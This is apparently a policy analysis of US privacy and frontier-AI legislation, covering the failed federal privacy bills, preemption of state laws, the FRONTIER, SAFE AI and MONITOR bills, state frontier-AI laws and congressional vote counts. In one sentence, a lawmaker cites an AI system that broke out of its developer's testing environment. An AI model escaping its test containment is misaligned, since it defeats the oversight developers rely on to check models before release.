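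No other state copied California's law. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) traces the other state laws to a bill that Washington State considered from 2019 but never enacted, largely because legislators could not agree on private lawsuits. Virginia passed a version in 2021, and others followed. Francis suggests that California's law changed too often to serve as a model and that coordinated lobbying for the Washington version may also have helped it spread.

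| Year | States that passed a general privacy law | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 |
| 2021 | Virginia, Colorado | 3 |
| 2022 | Utah, Connecticut | 5 |
| 2023 | Delaware, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas | 12 |
| 2024 | Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Rhode Island | 19 |
| 2025 | None | 19 |
| 2026 | Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Vermont | 23 |

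The yearly lists up to 2025 come partly from *US State Privacy Laws Overview* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The total of 23 comes from Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, published by a technology trade group. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, counts 24, probably because it includes Florida, whose law mostly applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

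Democratic governments passed ten of the 23 laws, Republican governments eleven, and divided governments two, in Kentucky and Vermont. Roughly a fifth of states had divided governments in these years, so they passed somewhat fewer laws than their share, but two laws are too few to support a firm conclusion. Both parties were willing to regulate privacy where they had full control and faced no 60-vote threshold.

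In Vermont, divided government delayed a privacy law and removed one way of enforcing it. In 2024 the Democratic legislature passed a bill that would have let consumers sue some companies. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it, partly because of that provision, and the state senate failed to override him. The 2026 law keeps most of the bill's substance but doesn't let consumers sue. ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) still ranks it among the most progressive state privacy laws, with a wider definition of sensitive data than any other state's.

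Of the 23 state privacy laws, only California's lets consumers sue, and only over data breaches. Massachusetts may become the second state to allow suits. Its House voted 146 to 0 in June for a bill that would permit them in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). Both chambers have now passed bills, but the right to sue is still in dispute as they work out a final text.

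### Why the general federal bills failed

Every serious attempt at a general federal privacy law has faced the same two disputes. Republicans and most business groups want the law to preempt state privacy laws, and Democrats and consumer groups want people to be able to sue companies that break it. In 2020 Cameron Kerry, a former Commerce Department official now at the Brookings Institution, and several colleagues proposed that Congress displace most state privacy laws and in return give Americans strong protections and some right to sue.

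| Bill | Party control | State laws | Private lawsuits | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Unified Democratic | Displaced, with exceptions | Allowed after two years | Speaker did not schedule a vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Divided; Republican House | Displaced, with exceptions | Allowed at once | Committee canceled its markup |
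| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | Unified Republican | Displaced almost entirely | None | Parties split at the first hearing |

The 2022 bill came closest. Pallone, McMorris Rodgers and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, negotiated it, and the House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) noted that observers saw novel compromises on preemption and lawsuits.

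California officials then campaigned against the bill. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had already proposed an amendment letting states keep any stricter law, but only California members of the committee voted for it. In *Federal Preemption of California's Landmark Privacy Law* (2022), the speaker of the state assembly had written to Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, that the bill undermined the will of California's voters. Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said the bill should not override the state's law, and she never brought it to a vote. Most members would probably have voted for it. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, recalls that some influential California members were ready to defy her.

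The Senate might have stopped the bill anyway. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, complained of "major enforcement holes" and said that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, would not bring it up, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill*. She thought a bill with weak enforcement did not justify overriding state laws. The US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, complained that the right to sue was too broad and the preemption not strict enough, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*.

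In April 2024, under divided government, Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers agreed on a new bill. It would have displaced most state privacy laws and let people sue immediately, which satisfied Cantwell but not Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on her committee. Cruz said the draft had "no chance of passing," according to Communications Daily's *Cruz Sees 'No Chance' for Privacy Bill; Cantwell Ready to Move* (2024). A third dispute arose over a section that banned discrimination in the use of personal data. McMorris Rodgers removed it to keep the support of Republicans who disliked it, and many Democrats and civil rights groups then withdrew theirs. Kerry writes that the Republican House leaders, Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise, had reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold a committee vote. Her committee canceled its June session.

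Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025 and stopped seeking a trade with Democrats. An all-Republican working group spent more than a year on a bill, and John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act on 22 April 2026. It draws on the more lenient state laws, overrides nearly all state privacy laws and gives individuals no right to sue. At a June hearing the parties disagreed over whether Congress should override stronger state protections. By September no bipartisan bill had any real momentum, according to Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026).

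The bill was never likely to attract the seven Democratic senators it needed, because it didn't give Democrats the right for individuals to sue or the room for stricter state laws that they wanted. Kerry calls the bill an opening position, and he may be right, but the committee had little time to negotiate before the election.

Privacy legislation failed under all three kinds of party control. Under unified Democratic government, Democrats blocked the trade because of preemption. Under divided government, Republicans blocked it, largely because of lawsuits. Under unified Republican government, nobody offered a trade. Curry and Lee's work on failed majority priorities suggests an outcome like this, since a party's internal disagreements often block its bills before the opposition has to.

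Party leaders and committee chairs did most of the blocking of the 2022 and 2024 privacy bills, neither of which got as far as a filibuster. This fits Cox and McCubbins's theory of agenda control better than Krehbiel's model of pivotal voters. A frontier AI bill could have the support of 60 senators and still fail because one party leader wants to protect a law in their home state.

The trade will not get easier in January. Pallone is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, according to Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. His party favors a right to sue and a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws standing. Trump and some Republican senators would have to accept both.

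### Does a patchwork push industry toward federal law?

Many people expect inconsistent state laws to lead to a federal one, because companies tire of following many sets of rules and lobby Congress for a single set. The best example is junk email. By 2003 more than 30 states had laws against it, and that September California passed a much tougher one that would have let recipients sue senders for up to $1,000 a message from 1 January 2004. Congress had debated the subject for years, but it then passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which the president signed that December. The act replaced most state spam laws, gave recipients no right to sue, and took effect on the day California's law would have.

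Breach notification is the counterexample, because Congress has passed rules for particular sectors, such as health care, but no general law. Companies have asked for a single federal standard since about 2005, and every state has had its own law since 2018, with different deadlines and definitions. Companies found they could cope by following the strictest rules everywhere or by hiring specialists.

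General privacy law falls between the two. Industry has asked for a federal law, and Jones's trade group was still asking for one in November. But in 2022 the Chamber of Commerce opposed the one bill that had a realistic chance of passing. Its members wanted uniform rules, but not if they brought more lawsuits.

Industry also reduced the pressure by shaping the state laws. BSA, a software trade group, finds in *2026 Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026) that 21 of the 22 state laws passed by late May had the same basic structure. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, also sees more similarities than differences among them. A company that complies in Virginia has done much of the work needed to comply in Texas. The laws could become less alike, since ArentFox Schiff finds that Republican states are easing the burden on business in new laws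 while Democratic states are adding requirements.

State laws reliably make companies want a federal law, but that demand has rarely been enough to pass one. Congress did pass a spam law, but the subject was narrow, the state law was expensive for companies, and Congress had a deadline. The federal law was also weaker than the state law it replaced. Supporters of AI safety rules who hope that state laws will force Congress to act should expect the industry to ask for a weaker federal law that replaces them.

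### Do states with laws resist preemption?

In July 2022, five states had general privacy laws, with ten senators and 80 House members. Now 23 states have them, with 46 senators and 209 House seats. If every member from these states defended the home-state law, a federal bill preempting those laws would be almost impossible to pass.

Officials from states with privacy laws do not all defend those laws against federal preemption. Colorado, Utah and Virginia also had members on the committee in 2022, and none of those members voted for Eshoo's amendment. Kerry writes that Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, was willing to accept preemption if the federal law was at least as strong as his state's.

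Weiser's condition helps explain why resistance to preemption depends on the gap between state and federal law, and why the number of state laws is a poor measure of it. Suppose we score privacy protection from 0 to 10, with states that have no general law at 0, typical state laws at 4 and the strictest at 7. A preemptive federal standard of 6 would raise protection by six points in 27 states and by two in most of the others, while the strictest states would lose one point. A standard of 4, closer to the SECURE Data Act, would add nothing in the typical states and lower protection in the strictest by three points. Officials in Alabama or Oklahoma would have little to defend in either case.

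But the gap doesn't fully explain California's behavior, because many experts thought the 2022 bill was stronger than the state's own law. According to the Brookings essay, three advocacy groups compared the two on 25 points and rated the federal bill stronger on 14, about equal on nine and weaker on two. The groups supported the bill, so their scoring may have been generous, but legal scholars who preferred to leave room for the states also thought it was stronger.

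Some of California's objections concerned the bill's future effects. *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation* defends Pelosi's decision, arguing that states need to be able to keep improving their laws as technology changes. A federal ceiling may look generous at first but become inadequate if Congress fails to update it for twenty years, as happened with the rules on old email.

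California also had organizations with a direct stake in its law. The state's privacy agency warned that the federal bill could leave it nearly unable to do its job, even though the bill let it enforce the new federal rules. Mactaggart's organization, Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022), told Pelosi that the bill would erase rights that almost 9.4 million people had voted for. No other state had all three of a dedicated privacy agency, a ballot campaign with money behind it, and a speaker of the House in its delegation.

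States that want to protect an AI law from Congress could give it its own office, budget and public campaign. The law would then have defenders when a preemption bill arrived, including any bill aimed at the frontier AI laws that California and New York have already passed. When only an attorney general enforces a law, alongside hundreds of others, few people's jobs depend on it. A state would gain the most by creating the office and campaign before Congress writes a general bill. California's privacy agency, for example, already existed by 2022 and had time to organize.

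## A bipartisan federal law on frontier AI

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the first broad bipartisan House bill on frontier AI. It offered federal safety duties in return for limits on state regulation, the kind of trade that had failed for privacy legislation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept those limits, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded her. Six months later there are three stronger proposals, only one of which has a Republican sponsor.

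### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, ran to nearly 300 pages by the Foundation for American Innovation's count and covered jobs and research as well as frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the draft's sponsors as writing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties."

The frontier part of the draft would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. CAISI would license private firms, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, to audit the developers. Violators could face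 fines of up to $1 million a day.

Few people besides the sponsors were satisfied with the draft. The House Democrats' commission on AI judged it inadequate, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called its limits on the states a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

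On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones above it in this table:

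| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Let a licensed evaluator judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

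A developer has to pass both the revenue and spending tests to reach a higher tier. A company that had spent $12 billion on its models but earned only $3 billion would count as large rather than very large. An auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, but no licensed evaluator would decide whether the framework was adequate.

The evaluator's standard is also looser than it sounds, because safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If a medical model had a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident that killed 10,000 people, the expected loss would be ten lives, so an evaluator who expected the model to save a hundred could approve it.

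If an evaluator decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then issue a provisional order that stops or restricts the model for up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts up to 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations would be a crime.

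LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the day of its introduction, when the House referred it to two committees.

### The stronger bills of November and December

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. On 19 November, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A full draft followed within two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

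*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place, which the July bill would not have done.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would put into law what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies.

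The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against federal standards before anyone, including the developer's own staff, used them. CAISI could also require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use those powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models harmed other people through actions nobody intended.

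| Bill | Main requirement | Who checks | If a model looks dangerous | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Safety framework and incident reports | Licensed private evaluators | Fines and court orders | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The same, in three tiers | Private auditors and licensed evaluators | Temporary emergency orders | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Evaluation without federal safety standards | Independent evaluators | Government can block it | None |
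| SAFE AI Act, draft | Federal safety standards and testing | Government staff inside companies | Government can block release | 1 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent evaluators | Government refuses approval | None |

As the bills became stronger, they lost Republican sponsors. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Two likely reasons are that the rules are tougher and that the revision no longer offers Republicans the uniform national standard Obernolte wanted from the start.

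Bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce these after 3 January. That gives the new committee chairs a chance to write their own bills.

### The votes in 2027

On the final Senate count and the House count of 4 December, and assuming that every member votes and no Democrat defects, the sponsors need these votes:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
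|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| House override of a veto | 290 | 260 | 30 |

Democrats could still win one or both of Louisiana's House runoffs on 12 December, which would cut the last figure to 29 or 28.

Cloture needs three-fifths of all senators, so any absence helps the filibuster, but an override needs only two-thirds of those voting, so a Republican absence makes an override easier. If six Republicans missed the override vote, 63 of the remaining 94 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need seven Republicans instead of eleven. Some senators might find it easier to miss a vote than to cast one against Trump.

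Each Democrat who opposes the bill adds one to the number of Republicans needed. If six of the 18 Democrats from states that Trump carried opposed licensing, cloture would take ten of the 44 Republicans and an override would take 17. Licensing would probably lose more of those Democrats than a duty to report incidents would.

Recent votes give some idea of how willing House Republicans are to defy Trump. In January 2026 the House tried to override his vetoes of two minor bills, one about a water pipeline in Colorado and the other about tribal land in Florida. Both bills had passed without a recorded vote, but the overrides fell short of the required two-thirds, at 248 to 177 and 236 to 188. On the pipeline, 35 Republicans voted against the president. The same share of the smaller Republican caucus in 2027 would be about 28, almost enough for an override. But a pipeline is a local matter,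 and Trump would probably fight harder over AI.

### Republicans who have backed oversight

Several Republicans have endorsed AI safety rules, though they support different ones. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives three Republicans' reasons for sponsoring the July bill. Obernolte wanted clear rules for developers and oversight of only the largest ones. Scott Franklin of Florida liked the spending thresholds, which exempt smaller companies. Erin Houchin of Indiana pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents should not stay secret.

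Maloy wants an outside check on companies and, unlike Obernolte, wants to let Utah and other states add safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Mike Lawler of New York sponsored a milder bill in March that would require companies to disclose information about how they build and train their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). Nathaniel Moran of Texas argued in December that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should offer safeguards that still let the country move fast.

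Those six would be a fifth of the 30 Republicans needed for an override, if all six were in the next House and accepted the same bill.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone further than any of them. In 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to create an AI testing program in the Energy Department. Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reports that Hawley wanted to verify that fast-growing AI systems were safe and worked. The bill's text on Congress.wiki also requires a plan for permanent oversight that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Jerry Moran of Kansas was among the sponsors of a 2024 bill, published on GovInfo, that would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

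Hawley and Jerry Moran could supply two of the four votes needed for cloture. Other Republican senators have criticized AI companies over child safety, jobs or copyright, but a senator who wants to protect children from chatbots might not vote to license frontier models. To override a veto, Democrats would need nine Republican senators besides Hawley and Moran, most of whom would have to break with the president on a subject where they have no record.

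### The case for a strong law in early 2027

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, made the most confident forecast the day after the election. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected a law stronger than the July FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. His argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

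Democrats seem to want a law. Their leaders have called AI a priority, and Trahan argued in December that the party can't wait until 2028. But Curry and Lee found that majority parties achieved nothing on about half of the goals they set, often because their own members disagreed. House Democrats already have two competing bills, and Schiff has a third in the Senate.

Hashim also thinks the scale of the defeat will free Republicans to oppose Trump, which would make it easier to find four senators. Some Republicans began blaming Trump for the result within a day. But the election mostly removed the Republicans who had the best reasons to compromise. Most of those who remain represent safe states, so they have more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat, and Trump's opinion still matters in a primary.

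Public opinion favors regulation. In 2025 a Gallup poll found that 80 percent of American adults, and 79 percent of Republicans, wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Hashim and colleagues report that a more recent poll by *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. But these polls don't measure how much people care about the issue. Senators can ignore a popular position that few people vote on, and Hashim wrote that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes in 2026, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

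Election spending may have become less of a threat to supporters of regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to Hashim, it lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, while committees that favor safety rules won big. Anthropic gave $20 million to one group on that side, Public First Action. But Democrats won almost everywhere in that election, so one lost race is weak evidence of what the industry's money can do. Hashim and colleagues expect far more spending in 2028.

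The AI companies have changed their positions, at least in public. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework, and in December Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Anthropic drafted a bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

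The largest developers now want a federal law, but probably a milder one than Hashim predicts. Businesses took much the same position on privacy and cybersecurity.

The president's signature is the hardest premise to defend. Hashim suggests that Trump, who hates losing, may replace the advisers who led him to defeat and sign something he would have rejected a year earlier. There is some support for this, since the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and a law requiring audits would add little to what Trump's own officials already want. Federal safety standards, or limits on how fast a company may improve its models, would be harder to get signed. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

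An outcome that depends on this many steps can be much less likely than any one of them. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that Democrats unite behind a strong bill, a 50 percent chance that they find enough Republican votes, and a 40 percent chance that Trump signs it. Multiplying these gives 14 percent. But the steps are linked, because many Republican senators will do whatever Trump does. If he supported the bill, the chance of finding the votes might rise to 90 percent, and the total would be 70 percent of 40 percent of 90 percent, or about 25 percent. The inputs are guesses, but they show why winning over Trump would matter more than winning over any senator.

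"The first few months" also looks optimistic. Congress took ten months to pass the cyber incident-reporting law after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and that law was narrower and less controversial. Committees first have to organize, hold hearings and agree on a text. The next annual defense act is a more natural vehicle, and Congress usually finishes it in December.

### Rival committees and the 2028 campaign

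IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that Trahan and Obernolte sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee but have no leadership posts there. Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the committee, can give their work priority or set it aside. The FRONTIER Act went to both Energy and Commerce and the House Science Committee. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted its own version of a different AI bill, which would put a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

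The Senate has similar rivalries, and Hawley's plan to put testing in the Energy Department would add to them, since the three newer bills would all put it in Commerce. A proposed Senate select committee on AI could combine the work. But select committees usually investigate, and they can't send a bill to the floor unless the Senate gives them that power. Without it, the new committee might take time and witnesses away from the committees that can advance bills.

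These disputes seem minor next to a veto, but committee chairs and party leaders were enough to stop the 2022 and 2024 privacy bills.

The presidential campaign will start to affect Congress well before 2028. Some Democrats may prefer to run on the issue, expecting to pass a stronger law in 2029 if they win. Republicans who want to answer voters' worries, as Nathaniel Moran advises, might support a modest law in 2027 to take the issue away from Democrats. The two parties are therefore more likely to agree on incident reports and audits than on licensing. Supporters also have a fairly short time to act, from the spring of 2027 until the primaries begin early the next year.

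### Duties that wait for an official

A law that Trump signed would still depend on the people he appointed to run it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, is the best test of this problem because its full text states when each duty begins. Some duties take effect automatically, but others take effect only after an official acts, as has been the case with the cyber incident-reporting duty since 2022.

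| Duty | When it starts | Can officials hold it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | At once | No |
| Safety framework and yearly audit | One year after the law passes | No |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | When the government sets up a reporting system, due in 180 days | Yes |
| Licensed evaluator judges the safeguards | One year after the government licenses its first evaluator | Yes |
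| Emergency orders | At once, if the secretary chooses to issue one | Yes |

The bill's strongest check is independent judgment of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. It is also the easiest to delay, because the duty would never begin if no official licensed an evaluator. A fixed starting date would solve this problem too.

Evaluators may also lack the methods they need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal framework relied on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act partly shares this problem, since it leaves license applicants to propose their own benchmarks and methods. Evaluators would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.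 Immunity might be needed to persuade anyone to take the job, but it would leave the threat of losing a license as the main check on evaluators, and the official who grants the licenses would also control whether they are revoked.

The SAFE AI Act avoids relying on private evaluators by using government ones, but Trump's appointees would hire and direct them. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem given how fast AI is improving. If the law passed after 20 July 2027, those measures would take effect under the next president. That might make the law easier for Trump to sign, and it would avoid leaving enforcement to an unwilling administration in the first year. His appointees could still use the 18 months to write weak standards, or write none at all.

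The June draft had the opposite weakness. DLA Piper points out that the draft's transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, along with its limits on state law.

### Who runs the office, and who else can sue

Under the July bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge, an under secretary for AI security, without a Senate vote. Requiring confirmation would give the Democratic majority some control over the choice, because its 56 senators could reject a nominee by simple majority. Trump could still leave the post empty or fill it with an acting official. Confirmation would also remove a possible legal objection. The Constitution lets department heads appoint only lesser officers, and a company challenging a rule could argue that someone who regulates a whole industry is not one.

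The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above normal government rates. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the online forum LessWrong, predicts that the July bill would produce an underpowered office without comparable resources. Lewis found that Congress often insulates agencies it creates under divided government, but an office that depends on the commerce secretary for its leader and staff would have very little insulation.

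If federal officials do nothing, state attorneys general can enforce the July bill's duties and seek fines of up to $1 million a day. This safeguard is useful but has a gap. Once the US attorney general sues a company over a violation, the states must stop their own cases over the same violation and may not start new ones until the federal case ends. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Letting the states continue alongside the federal case would close the gap, although developers would object that they might pay twice.

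Employees are another source of information that does not depend on the enthusiasm of federal officials. The June draft protected people who reported violations of federal AI law and offered reinstatement and double back pay to those who suffered retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, also on LessWrong, notes that the July bill omits all of this, though it invites the public to report incidents confidentially. Whistleblower protections place little burden on companies and have often attracted Republican support, so they might be among the easier provisions to restore.

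If a president did not want to enforce the SAFE AI Act, its liability rules would do the most to keep pressure on developers, because injured people could sue without waiting for the government. Republicans would probably want those rules removed. Sponsors who gave them up could ask in exchange for provisions that Trump's appointees cannot easily undo, such as fixed starting dates.

They could also replace "increase" with "adjust" in the July bill so that the under secretary could lower, as well as raise, the computing threshold that defines a frontier model. As written, the bill allows only increases. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, regulators could not lower the threshold to cover them. An official who wanted to regulate fewer companies could raise it, and a later one might have no power to reverse the change.

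## State laws on frontier AI and federal preemption

No federal frontier AI bill has reached a floor vote, but California has had a law in force since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress therefore has to decide both what a federal law should require and what happens to the state laws.

### What the three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall on companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to National Law Review.

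SB 53 sets no particular standards for these frameworks, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines in much the same way as the FRONTIER Act. Under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

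Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymized yearly summaries of these reports (McGuireWoods, 2025). The act protects employees who report dangers, and those who win a retaliation lawsuit can recover their legal fees.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with language close to California's. The amended act created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has some power to write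 rules.

Illinois copied the same model and added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). DLA Piper considers the three laws otherwise very similar. The Illinois penalties and dates below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

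| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
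| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Party control | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |

A developer can comply with all three laws fairly easily, though law firms often describe them as a patchwork. Publishing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours (or 24 in an emergency) and hiring an auditor would meet most of the requirements in all three states. As with privacy, similar state laws reduce the pressure on industry to seek a federal law.

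### Why these states could act

State bills can usually pass without a supermajority, and in early 2026 one party held both the governorship and the legislature in 39 of the 50 states. When he signed the Illinois act, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

One-party control made these laws possible but did not guarantee strong ones. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Mission Local reported that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after eight members of Congress from California wrote to him that the bill's concerns were hypothetical. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how its replacement, SB 53, also lost safety and liability provisions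 after industry lobbying. In California and New York, the main obstacle to a strong law was a governor from the same party as the legislature.

Some Republicans supported these laws. Nobody in the California Senate voted against an earlier version of SB 53, and the Assembly passed the final one 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously (Varona 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. Democrats held 40 of that chamber's 59 seats, so at least 12 Republicans voted yes. No state under Republican or divided control has passed a law like these, but the Illinois votes suggest that disclosure and audit requirements could pass in such states.

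### Whether California's rules became national practice

A company that wants to sell in a large state may find it simpler to follow that state's rules everywhere. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) claims that the three states have already created "essentially a national framework."

State disclosure rules have effects beyond the state, because a framework that a company posts online for California can also be read in Texas. But California's SB 53 did not prompt most of the frameworks. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that it codified commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. For those companies, the law made existing promises enforceable, which is useful if a company later wants to break them.

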